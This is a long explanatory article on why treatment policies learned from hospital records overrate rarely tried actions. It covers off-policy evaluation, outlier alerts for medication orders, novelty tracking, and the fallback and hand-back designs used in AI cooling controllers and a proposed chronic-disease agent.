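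Some of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors may come from the way its developers prepared the records. They cut off each record after 20 steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome to the last step. The model treats that step as the end of the stay, even if the patient was still in intensive care and receiving vasopressors. In simulations by Ji and colleagues, patients were still on a vasopressor at the end of 53% of the stays they survived, compared with 5% in the training records. A real patient would normally stop taking the drug and remain under observation before leaving.

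Komorowski and colleagues reported that simulated stays lasted 14.5 steps on average, compared with 14.4 in the data. Ji and colleagues compared the full distribution of stay lengths and found that the model produced far too many very short stays, a problem the averages did not reveal.

### Testing a policy on old records

Testing the new policy before any patient receives its doses may not catch these errors, because the test also has to use old records, in which doctors followed their own judgment. Estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation.

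The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. If πₑ is the probability that the new policy takes an action and π_b is the probability that doctors took it, a patient's weight is

w = product over all steps of πₑ(action | state) / π_b(action | state).

In the state with 632 records, doctors took the recommended action six times, or 0.95% of the time. For that step, each of those six patients gets a weight of 1 / 0.0095, or about 105, and everyone else gets zero. All six survived, and together they represent all 632 records, so the method estimates a survival rate of 100%, as the model did.

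Testing on separate patients is of limited help. If the training set is 80% of the data and has six patients who received this treatment, the other 20% should have only one or two. Their doctors will also have had the same unrecorded reasons for giving it, so confounding affects the test as well.

For the test, Komorowski and colleagues changed their policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This prevents weights of exactly zero, but the six patients in the example above would still carry about 99% of the total weight.

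Long stays make matters worse because the weights multiply. If doctors independently agree with the policy on 70% of decisions, they will agree on all 13 decisions of an average stay only about 1% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy on 3,855 patients and found that only 25 had a weight above zero. These 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

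With 25 patients and a mortality of 21%, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the test could easily fail to detect that a treatment policy halved or doubled the number of deaths. At the same rate of agreement, even the AI Clinician's test on 79,073 admissions would leave only about 500 patients, most with short stays.

Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. Another common definition also allows for unequal weights:

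effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

If one patient has a weight of 100 and a hundred others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4, although 101 patients contribute. Anyone who reports the estimated value of a policy should report this number too.

Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, is one way to make the estimates less erratic, though it introduces some bias. It divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within a plausible range. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, estimates without this step were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

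### When giving no treatment scores best

Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors. Using one weighted method, Gottesman and colleagues also found that this policy scored higher than every other policy they tried. No one would recommend it for sepsis. It scores well because only patients who received neither treatment match it, and they were less ill to begin with.

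Komorowski and colleagues gave the same explanation in their reply, but argued that it doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave and so is very different from a policy of never treating anyone. This answers the charge that their policy scores well simply by withholding treatment. But by giving this explanation, they also accept that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. The AI Clinician's high score is therefore weak evidence, because the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations could be unusual in some other way.

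In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues also presented evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Plotted against the difference in dose, mortality forms a U shape with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same chart for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and got similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the dose levels in the grid are close to zero compared with the highest doses. The patients whose doses differ greatly from those of almost any policy are therefore mainly those who were very ill.

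In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of this chart, which is that it averages the differences over a patient's stay, so someone who received a liter too much and later a liter too little counts as a perfect match. They added a version that adds up the differences regardless of direction, but that version doesn't remove the effect of illness on doses.

### Penalties for thin support

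Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to limit a system to actions that doctors took often enough to evaluate, and to prefer policies close to current practice, because researchers can learn from old records which of the doctors' decisions worked best, but can't discover a good treatment that nobody tried. The AI Clinician follows this advice by requiring at least five records, but five is too few.

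A higher minimum would have excluded the six-patient action, but any fixed minimum treats actions just above and below it very differently. The system could choose the action with the highest lower confidence limit on survival rather than the highest estimate. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 61% for the six patients and about 87% for the 161 patients, so the system would recommend the doctors' usual treatment.

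A simpler version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows. With a penalty of 50 / √n percentage points, the scores would be

100 − 50 / √6 ≈ 80 for the rare action and 92 − 50 / √161 ≈ 88 for the common one.

The developer has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the system still recommends actions whose estimates are high by luck, and if it is too large, the system only copies doctors. In this example, the system recommends the rare action if the penalty is below about 25 / √n.

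Counting cases becomes difficult when a neural network replaces the 750 states, because almost no two patients then have identical inputs. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that such systems can overestimate the value of actions they have never seen, even if all the training data come from perfect decisions. The network has to estimate the values of those actions, and choosing the highest value then selects estimates that are too high.

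*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) lists three established ways to prevent this. Conservative methods lower the estimated values of rarely recorded actions during training. Behavior-constrained methods keep the policy close to what doctors did. In-sample methods learn without using the network to estimate the value of unrecorded actions. All three address the lack of data on rare actions, but none removes confounding, since even an action recorded thousands of times can appear beneficial for reasons other than its own effect.

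### Bootstrap uncertainty for sepsis doses

Liu and colleagues built a system that gives doctors a range of doses. They used data from 21,189 intensive-care stays with sepsis, and their model has 200 states and 30 actions. Each of the 6,000 combinations of state and action has 56 records on average, but many have far fewer.

They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap. They built a new data set by drawing patients at random from the training data, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and calculated all the action values from it. They then repeated the process 100 times. If an action's value depends on a few patients with different outcomes, it changes a lot from one repeat to the next.

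The system then sorts the actions in each state into three groups. It marks those that doctors never took, rejects those with values significantly below that of the best action, and accepts the rest. Marking the untried actions separately helps doctors distinguish treatments that lack evidence from those that the evidence suggests are bad. When many doses are acceptable, the doctor can see that the records don't strongly favor one.

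The system rejected 69.9% of the doses that doctors had given, at a stated confidence of 99%. That is surprisingly high confidence for such noisy data, and the test may be partly responsible. It compares the 100 bootstrap values for one action with the 100 for the best action, as if each were a separate observation. With 100 values on each side, it can reject an action whose average is only about half a standard deviation lower. With 1,000 repeats it would reject even smaller differences, although the extra repeats add no patients. Counting how often an action beats the best one across the repeats would be more informative.

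The bootstrap also fails in the six-patient example. If all six patients survived, any sample drawn from them contains only survivors, so survival appears certain. The estimated value could still vary a little because the patients passed through different states. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect coincidences in the original data or biases such as confounding. A lower confidence limit based on the number of patients works much better when every patient survived.

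To reduce confounding, Liu and colleagues redefined the states by weighting the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome more heavily before clustering. Patients with and without septic shock were then less likely to end up in the same state, and when they did, doctors had given them more similar doses. This helps only with differences that appear in the records.

### Newer systems and missing treatments

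Research on offline learning for sepsis has continued, and treatments with few examples in the data are now a standard concern. *medR* (2026) uses a behavior-constrained method for sepsis doses and ventilator settings. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies a support constraint to the care of children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

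In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a language model trained to imitate doctors gives a probability to each of 25 dose combinations and proposes candidates. The candidates should therefore exclude treatments that doctors almost never gave. A second model then picks the candidate with the best estimated long-term value. The language model writes its explanation only after the choice, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the dose.

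Researchers still have to show that these systems' doses are better than the doctors'. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that its researchers can't test on live patients, and its measures include how often the policy agrees with doctors. Agreement shows that a policy has precedents but not that it improves on them, since a policy that copied every decision would agree perfectly without improving treatment.

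Records can also omit treatments. Liu and colleagues warn that a missing entry makes it look as if the doctor gave a lower dose, which distorts both the number of precedents and their outcomes. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) presents a method for data with hidden actions and tests it on 500 sepsis stays. A policy of always giving intravenous fluids had the best estimated organ-failure score, at 62.1 (lower is better), compared with 68.6 for never giving them. The paper suggests that allowing for hidden actions can change which policy looks best. All 500 stays were long and had complete records, so the result may not apply to other patients.

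### How doctors respond to weak recommendations

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that finds the 100 past cases most similar to each new patient, sorts them by the treatment they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Its grid has 12 treatments, so each has more precedents than it would in a grid of 25. Even so, 100 cases spread evenly over 12 treatments would leave about eight for each.

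On old records from 6,928 patients, the estimated value of the system's policy was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with widely differing treatment options, it was 1.43 points lower. That difference could be chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the drop to the complexity of the cases. Thin support might contribute, because when similar patients received many different treatments, fewer received any particular one. These estimates come from weighted importance sampling, so they have the weaknesses described above.

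The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 US critical-care physicians and asked five sepsis experts to rate every possible treatment. Physicians who always followed the system's single recommendation would have chosen a best-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Those who saw the recommendation chose a best-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, many physicians who saw it chose a nearby treatment on the grid instead, and these choices were often good.

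But bad advice also influenced the physicians. Of those who saw the recommendation, 26.8% chose exactly that treatment, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't see it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. An unreliable recommendation therefore still needs a warning even when a doctor makes the final decision. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest marking complex cases visually, but they didn't test this in their experiment or tell physicians how many similar patients had received the treatment.

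The experiment used written cases, so it can't show whether patients would live longer. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the team planned to try the system in UK hospitals. A trial can provide evidence that old records lack because researchers can give a rare treatment to enough patients to measure its effect. Assigning the treatment at random also prevents doctors' unrecorded reasons from determining who receives it.

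## Unusual medication orders: scoring how rare a decision is

The AI Clinician recommended doses without showing how rarely doctors had given them. Software that measures how unusual an order is already exists, but hospitals use it to check doctors' own orders. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes the method as anomaly detection. A model learns from past records which orders are likely in a given context, and the software flags any that are very improbable. The assumption is that an order almost no one else would have made is often a mistake.

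### From counts to surprise

The score works as follows:

1. Describe the patient by a set of facts, x, and find similar patients in the records.
2. Estimate p(a|x), the probability that doctors take action a for such a patient. The simplest estimate is the share of similar patients who received a.
3. Smooth the estimate, so that a small number of patients can't make it zero. If c of n similar patients received the action, and its share among all patients is q, then use p = (c + kq) / (n + k). A larger k gives more weight to the overall share.
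4. Calculate the surprise, −log₂ p(a|x), in bits. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and each further halving adds another.
5. Raise a flag if the surprise exceeds a threshold, here 7 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.8%.

The table gives invented figures, before smoothing, for two drugs. Heparin is common in hospitals, but doctors avoid it for patients who are bleeding.

| Order | Compared with | Past orders | Share | Surprise |
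|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin | All patients | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| Heparin | Patients with a bleeding ulcer | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 7.6 bits |
| Antivenom | All patients | 4 of 10,000 | 0.04% | 11.3 bits |
| Antivenom | Patients with a venomous snakebite | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.3 bits |

If the software compared each order with orders for all patients, it would flag antivenom for a snakebite and allow heparin for a bleeding ulcer. Comparing each order with orders for similar patients reverses both results.

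None of the five snakebite patients received heparin, so without smoothing, the surprise of a heparin order would be infinite, although five patients are far too few to show that the order is unusual. With k = 1, the estimate is 0.6 / 6 = 10%, or 3.3 bits, and the software does not flag the order. For the patient with the ulcer, the same smoothing only raises the estimate from 0.5% to 0.65%, or 7.3 bits, so the software still flags the order. With k = 10, the estimate would rise to 2%, or 5.7 bits, and the software would miss this dangerous order.

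The 10% estimate for the snakebite patient comes entirely from other kinds of patients. A low surprise score therefore doesn't mean an order has precedents, so the software should show the support next to the score.

The choice of facts in x also matters. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticizes an earlier system for considering only the dose and how often the patient takes it. A normal dose for an adult may be an overdose for a small child, so age and weight belong in x too.

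Defining actions too narrowly causes false alarms. Suppose doctors choose equally often among 150 sensible combinations of drug, dose and timing. Each has a probability of 0.67% and a surprise of 7.2 bits, so the software would flag every one. Grouping interchangeable treatments into one action avoids this.

### Missing orders in Pittsburgh

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested this kind of score on the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a Pittsburgh hospital. They built a separate model for each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs. Each used the patient's record at 8 a.m. to estimate the probability that doctors would order that test or drug in the next 24 hours.

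The models can also flag an omission. If doctors give a drug to 95% of similar patients, the probability of withholding it is 5%. In one case, a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, received a one-week order for it after surgery. The patient stayed longer than planned, but no one renewed the order, and the software raised an alert.

Hauskrecht and colleagues score an action as 1 − p instead of −log p. Both scores rank actions in the same order, but 1 − p barely separates the rarest ones. Actions with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% score 0.99 and 0.9999 with 1 − p, compared with 6.6 and 13.3 bits with −log p.

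The final score is the lower of two scores, one calculated from the patient's data before the decision and the other from data from the next day. If stopping a drug scores 0.95 on Monday's data but 0.40 after Tuesday's test results, the final score is 0.40. This avoids alerts about decisions that look sensible once the next day's data arrives, but it delays correct alerts.

Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of the alerts, with three physicians judging each one. At least two of the three considered the alert useful in 121 cases (55%), and at least two would have acted on it in 114 (51%). The share of useful alerts rose from 25% for the lowest scores to 66% for the highest.

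Many of the highest-scoring alerts were for missing laboratory tests, which were more often useful regardless of score. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* reports results for each alert type, so the effect of the score can be separated from the effect of the type.

| Type of alert | Useful, score below 0.8 | Useful, score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 16 of 31 (52%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
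| Drug continued unexpectedly | 22 of 47 (47%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 17 of 45 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Higher scores did better for every type, but for the two kinds of drug alert the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a decision with a score of 0.8 isn't very unusual, since doctors treated about one in five similar patients the same way.

These shares also depend on who judges the alerts. Pairs of physicians reviewing the same alerts agreed on their usefulness only 59% to 80% of the time. The reviewed sample was also weighted toward high-scoring alerts, so the overall 55% is probably higher than it would be for all the alerts generated.

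Many false alerts came from information missing from the data. One advised doctors to continue heparin for a patient who was back in surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written notes, which the software didn't use. Other false alerts occurred because a doctor had chosen a less common alternative or was switching a patient from one drug to another.

The method was least able to judge the rarest actions. The researchers excluded drugs and tests used for fewer than 20 patients, and kept only the models that predicted doctors' orders reasonably well. Software that scores a machine's decisions would need a separate rule for actions with too few records to model, such as flagging them all.

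Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues, in *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, applied the method to 24,658 intensive-care admissions. They set a separate threshold for each action a, so that

alert rate for a = α × share of cases in which doctors order a.

With α = 0.05, a drug that doctors order on 40% of days can cause alerts on 2% of days, while one ordered on 2% of days can cause alerts on only 0.1%. This prevents a few very common drugs from producing nearly all the alerts. Sixteen physicians judged 52% of the alerts to be right (44% of those for drugs and 66% of those for laboratory tests). The researchers estimated that the software would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients.

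In 2016, Hauskrecht and colleagues published a fuller study of these admissions. They trained the models on 16,500 admissions and used the other 8,158 to generate alerts. Eighteen intensive-care clinicians assessed 240 alerts, and the share they judged right ranged from 44% to 71%. For drug alerts alone, it ranged from 31% to 61%. Because all these tests used old records, none could measure how often an alert would change an order.

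### MedAware in Boston and Israel

The Israeli company MedAware sells software that flags unusual prescriptions. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) ran it on five years of records from 747,985 outpatients at practices affiliated with two academic medical centers. It generated 15,693 alerts, about one for every 48 patients. The researchers reviewed 300 patients' charts and found that three-quarters of the alerts were valid. They judged 75% of the valid alerts clinically useful, or about 56% of the alerts reviewed.

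A follow-up study gave similar results. MedCity News reports that the software raised 10,668 alerts, that 92% of a sample of 300 were accurate according to the available data, and that 79.7% were "clinically valuable". It compares the 79.7% with 75% in 2017, but the 2017 figure was the share of valid alerts that were useful, not the share of all alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* calls the 79.7% "clinically valid". If that is correct, it should be compared with the three-quarters of alerts that were valid in the earlier study, and with samples of 300 the increase could be due to chance.

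The follow-up also estimated that existing software would have missed 68.2% of the potential errors. MedCity News reports that MedAware did not help design or fund the study.

In 2019, Segal and colleagues published a 16-month test of the software in live use on one medical ward at Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, where it ran alongside the hospital's older system. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review of the field, notes that the test covered a single site and a restricted group of patients.

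*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 282 alerts for 78,017 prescriptions (0.4%), or about four a week. Staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid. Doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions, or 48% of the alerts, although the study's summary gives 43%. The study doesn't explain how the software calculates its scores, probably for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check the method.

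Sheba's older system used fixed rules, for example about allergies and drug combinations. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts, that they were five times more relevant, and that they led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The last two figures are probably rates per alert. If so, the older system still produced about 20 times as many relevant alerts and 12 times as many changes in total, along with far more useless alerts, so MedAware can't have caught everything the rules did.

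A 600-bed hospital with no previous software of this kind tested MedAware more recently. It first ran models from another medical center on 226,804 past orders. The models flagged 1.2% of the orders, and 69% of the alerts that staff analyzed were relevant. The hospital then adjusted the models to local practice and used them live, and they flagged 1.6% of orders. Of the 399 live alerts, 72% were relevant and 41% led doctors to cancel or change the order.

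Neither live test shows how many of these changes the alerts caused, because doctors often change orders anyway when a patient improves or a test result arrives. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with alerts that doctors don't see.

A trial at two Pittsburgh hospitals compares hidden outlier alerts with visible ones. It began in June 2025 and aims to include 3,000 patients, according to a registry entry on Syfrah (2025). Groups switch from hidden to visible alerts at different times (a stepped-wedge design), and the main outcome is how often clinicians act after each kind. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* lists the US National Institutes of Health among the funders.

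The software raises about 30 alerts a day in each intensive-care unit, and about five reach the treating clinicians. TrialX's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* explains that another clinician first checks each alert against the patient's record and passes on only those that seem relevant. This screening limits alarm fatigue, but the trial will therefore test the software together with a clinician rather than the software alone.

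### Scoring a machine's recommendations

The same calculation works whether a doctor or a machine proposes the action. A hospital could train the model on doctors' orders and use it to score a machine's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

The share of flags that are right will probably be different for a machine's decisions. The doctors in Pittsburgh sometimes had good reasons that were missing from the data, as with the bleeding patient. A machine that uses only those data can't take such reasons into account, so its unusual recommendations may be wrong more often. But doctors also make mistakes that a machine may never make, such as opening the wrong patient's record.

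Machines also repeat their errors. A tired doctor may misplace a decimal point once, but software with a faulty unit conversion will get the dose wrong for every patient, so a reviewer who finds the cause of one flag may be able to resolve hundreds.

The hospital would therefore need its own estimate of how often the flags are right. It could ask doctors to review 100 flagged and 100 unflagged recommendations without telling them which are which. Reviewing the unflagged ones would help the hospital estimate how many errors the score misses. The chart reviews in Boston and Pittsburgh can't provide that estimate because they covered only alerts.

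### Decisions the system has never made before

A hospital can also compare a system with its own history by tracking how often it does something new. Suppose a dosing system has made 10,000 decisions, which staff have sorted into types by drug, dose range and kind of patient. Of these types, 40 occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next decision will be of a new type:

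P(new type) ≈ (types that occurred once) / (all decisions) = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

We can see why by removing a random decision from the log and treating it as the next one. Its type will be missing from the rest of the log only if that type occurred exactly once, which is true of 40 decisions in 10,000.

The next batch of 500 decisions should therefore include about two new types. If new types appear independently, about one batch in 220 would contain seven or more by chance, so seven is a reasonable limit for a flag. Fifteen would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million batches and would warrant flagging the whole system, even if each of the 15 decisions looked acceptable on its own.

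Staff would then look for what the new decisions have in common. They may all involve patients from a new children's ward, for whom the system has no training data. The cause could also be harmless, such as a new tablet size in the pharmacy.

Too few new types can also be a warning. The system should produce about eight new types in 2,000 decisions, so the probability of seeing none is about 0.03%. Their absence could mean that an input has failed and the system is recommending the same few doses to everyone.

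This check depends on how staff define the types of decision. If they record every dose to the nearest tenth of a milligram, most decisions will count as new and a real change will be hard to notice. The check also counts a new type only once, however often the system repeats it. Staff therefore need a chart of how often each type occurs to detect a system that keeps making the same new decision, like the heparin pump described earlier.

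### Move 37

A rare decision may be better than the usual one. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo includes a model of human play trained on the games of strong players. David Silver, who led the project, said this model gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000, which is a surprise of about 13.3 bits. A score based on human decisions would therefore have flagged one of the most admired moves in Go.

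But AlphaGo could check the move by search. The rules of Go determine what position follows each move, so the program could examine many continuations and estimate its chance of winning from them. It used its model of human play only to choose which moves to examine first. AlphaGo had also learned from millions of games against itself, in which a bad experiment did no harm.

There are no exact rules for predicting how a patient will respond to a drug. The AI Clinician had a model of what happens after each dose, but the model came from the same records as the recommendations, so searching it couldn't reveal that the six survivors described earlier had been lucky.

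Search can also fail when a move is rare. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and the program lost. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that AlphaGo had made its mistake on the next move, the 79th, but that its estimate of its chances of winning did not reflect the mistake until around move 87. A flag on Lee's move would have warned earlier that the program had not examined the position well.

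Move 37 is a good argument against automatically blocking rare decisions, but a much weaker one against flagging them, because flagging a decision only means that someone checks it. When no reliable simulation exists, a specialist can compare the recommendation with guidelines and trials, but may still reject a real improvement because it is unfamiliar. If a system keeps making the same unusual but plausible recommendation, researchers could therefore test it in a trial.

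### Common decisions that are wrong

A score based on past practice can't detect an error that most doctors make. In the 1980s, doctors often gave drugs such as flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that flecainide and a related drug more than doubled the death rate in these patients. Software trained on earlier records would not have flagged these prescriptions, and might have flagged decisions to withhold the drugs.

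Rarity scores also seem to miss most ordinary errors. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues, 2020) used MedAware's flags to study 1,652,896 orders at Sheba. The software flagged 3,738 of them, or 0.23%, while other studies have found errors in 2% to 14% of prescriptions. If 80% of the flags were right, the software found about 9% of the errors at a true error rate of 2%, and about 1% at a rate of 14%. These figures are rough because studies define errors differently, but Leviatan and colleagues also think the software misses many errors.

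The flags seem to be related to mistakes. The software flagged 0.37% of doctors' first five orders for a drug, compared with 0.13% of orders once they had prescribed it more than 40 times. Inexperience is a plausible reason, but doctors' first few orders also include more of the drugs that everyone prescribes rarely. The software has fewer examples of those drugs, which could raise their scores. MedAware partly funded the study, and its co-founder, Gideon Stein, was a co-author.

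Random checks, like those described earlier for the mental health classifier, can catch some of the errors that the score misses. A pharmacist who can review 50 orders a day could check 40 flagged orders and 10 unflagged ones chosen at random. If 2% of unflagged orders contain an error, the pharmacist would find about one error in the random sample every five days.

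## What happens after a flag: a cooling plant and a chronic-disease agent

A pharmacist can phone a doctor about a flagged order, but a large cooling plant needs a new decision every few minutes, day and night, which leaves no time to ask anyone. The plant's designers so have to decide in advance what happens to a doubtful output and what takes over if the controller fails.

In 2016, Google began using software that gave advice on cooling its data centers, which staff could choose whether to follow. The software cut the energy needed for cooling by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the operators found the advice too laborious to carry out. Google therefore let a new version control the cooling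 at several data centers directly.

### Removing doubtful settings

The 2018 controller works as follows:

1. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The controller discards settings in which it has low confidence and those that would break the operators' safety limits.
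4. It sends the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use to the data center.
5. The data center's own control system checks these settings against a separate set of limits before applying them.

If the controller breaks a limit anyway, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state. It falls back on the ordinary rules the industry already uses, and the transfer is gradual so the equipment doesn't have to change suddenly. Operators can also take over at any time.

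Gamble and Gao report savings that grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They compare the controller with the plants' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement. Google limited the controller to a narrow range of settings for safety, accepting smaller savings, and this may be why the advisory version saved more.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a successor for commercial buildings. DeepMind and Google developed it and tested it with Trane, which supplies building management systems. BCOOLER chooses 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run.

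BCOOLER measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of predictions from ten neural networks. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. For each possible action, they predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the readings of sensors that have to stay within limits. The standard deviation should be small for actions that are common in the data and larger for rare ones, so it is used in place of counting precedents.

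At each step, the software generates about 100,000 actions that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the settings. It then checks 24 limits on future sensor readings by adding one standard deviation to each prediction. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and three actions remain:

| Action | Predicted temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Predicted power | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
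| A | 44.5°F | 44.7°F | 500 kW | 510 kW |
| B | 44.2°F | 45.3°F | 470 kW | 500 kW |
| C | 43.9°F | 44.5°F | 490 kW | 530 kW |

The software removes B because its water might be too warm, although the predicted temperature is below the limit. C has lower predicted power than A, but the software chooses A because the networks' predictions differ more for C.

In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, the software instead favors uncertain actions that might save energy. It subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power, which gives 490 kW for A and 450 kW for C, so it is more likely to try C. B stays excluded. These experiments give BCOOLER the data on rare actions that the AI Clinician could never collect. They are acceptable because the temperature limits still apply and the result arrives within minutes.

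### When all ten networks are wrong

The networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. BCOOLER's early models learned from less than a year of data, in which the plant's ordinary controller had often used the same settings. They predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's needs alone, and often made no use of the settings at all. If none of the ten networks uses a setting, their predictions can agree closely even for a value of it that nobody has tried.

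Luo and colleagues used tests based on engineering knowledge to detect the problem. For example, running two chillers when the building needs little cooling takes more energy than running one. They changed only the number of chillers in a recorded case and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error to decide whether to deploy a new model.

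The models needed fewer inputs (50 of the 176 available) and different training data to pass these tests. The researchers trained only on BCOOLER's records and dropped the ordinary controller's, which were about ten times as numerous, because a large number of records helps little if they all contain the same decision.

### Handing control back

Both buildings kept their ordinary controller, which follows fixed rules that engineers have programmed. BCOOLER only recommends the targets, and control returns to the fixed rules in any of these situations:

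- No action satisfies all the limits, or a software fault prevents BCOOLER from producing one.
- BCOOLER has broken a limit by more than the tolerated amount.
- The developers or Trane are uncomfortable with its recommendations and switch it off.

After a manual shutdown, Trane has to flip a switch before BCOOLER can resume. This makes the system easy to stop and harder to restart, which makes sense when the fallback is known to work.

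Some handovers came from mistakes in the limits rather than from a bad model. Building managers had never had to write all their rules in mathematical form, and some combinations of rules left no permitted action. The team also compared BCOOLER's choices with the ordinary controller's and found that the ordinary controller sometimes did things that BCOOLER's limits prohibited. Trane then helped relax those limits.

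### Savings and stale sensors

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each site, alternating daily between it and the ordinary controller. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling needs. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. It stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the ordinary controller.

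This is much better evidence than a comparison with past years. But both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was near its maximum capacity, so the savings over a full year could be smaller. A typical building might save more, though, because engineers had tuned the ordinary controllers before the tests.

During the tests, the plant kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it when someone cleans them, and temperature sensors slowly drift. At one point, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor for the water supply, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit.

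That correction would become stale as soon as a technician fixed the sensor. A setting of 47°F would then produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. BCOOLER retrains daily on all the data so far, but if it has 30 days of data before the repair, the first day after it makes up only about 3% of the new training set. So even a system that retrains every day still needs the fallback.

Newer deployments seem poorly documented. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on these two tests for commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Without a public primary source, it doesn't count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to the one Google used there. Companies may run such controllers without publishing the results.

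### Three routes for a chronic-disease agent

In medicine, the fallback is usually a person, whose time is limited. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI agent for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The agent would suggest treatments and handle practical work such as booking appointments. A supervisory layer would send each proposed action down one of three routes.

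| Route | Typical action | When the agent would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | Scheduling a visit, sending a refill reminder | Practical action, low risk, high confidence, familiar kind of patient |
| Review with a default | A standard increase in medication | Treatment decision at or near the risk limit, or moderate confidence |
| Clinician's decision | Starting a novel medication | High risk, low confidence, unfamiliar kind of patient, or a conflict with the patient's wishes |

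Under the review route, the action goes ahead if the clinician doesn't respond in time. When a clinician's decision is required, nothing happens until someone has reviewed the case. Fixed rules also limit how often and when the agent may contact a patient, and the agent can't break them even when it expects a better result.

The proposal checks whether a patient is unfamiliar separately from whether the agent is confident. This is sensible because an agent can be confident about a kind of patient it has never seen, just as BCOOLER's networks could agree about untested settings.

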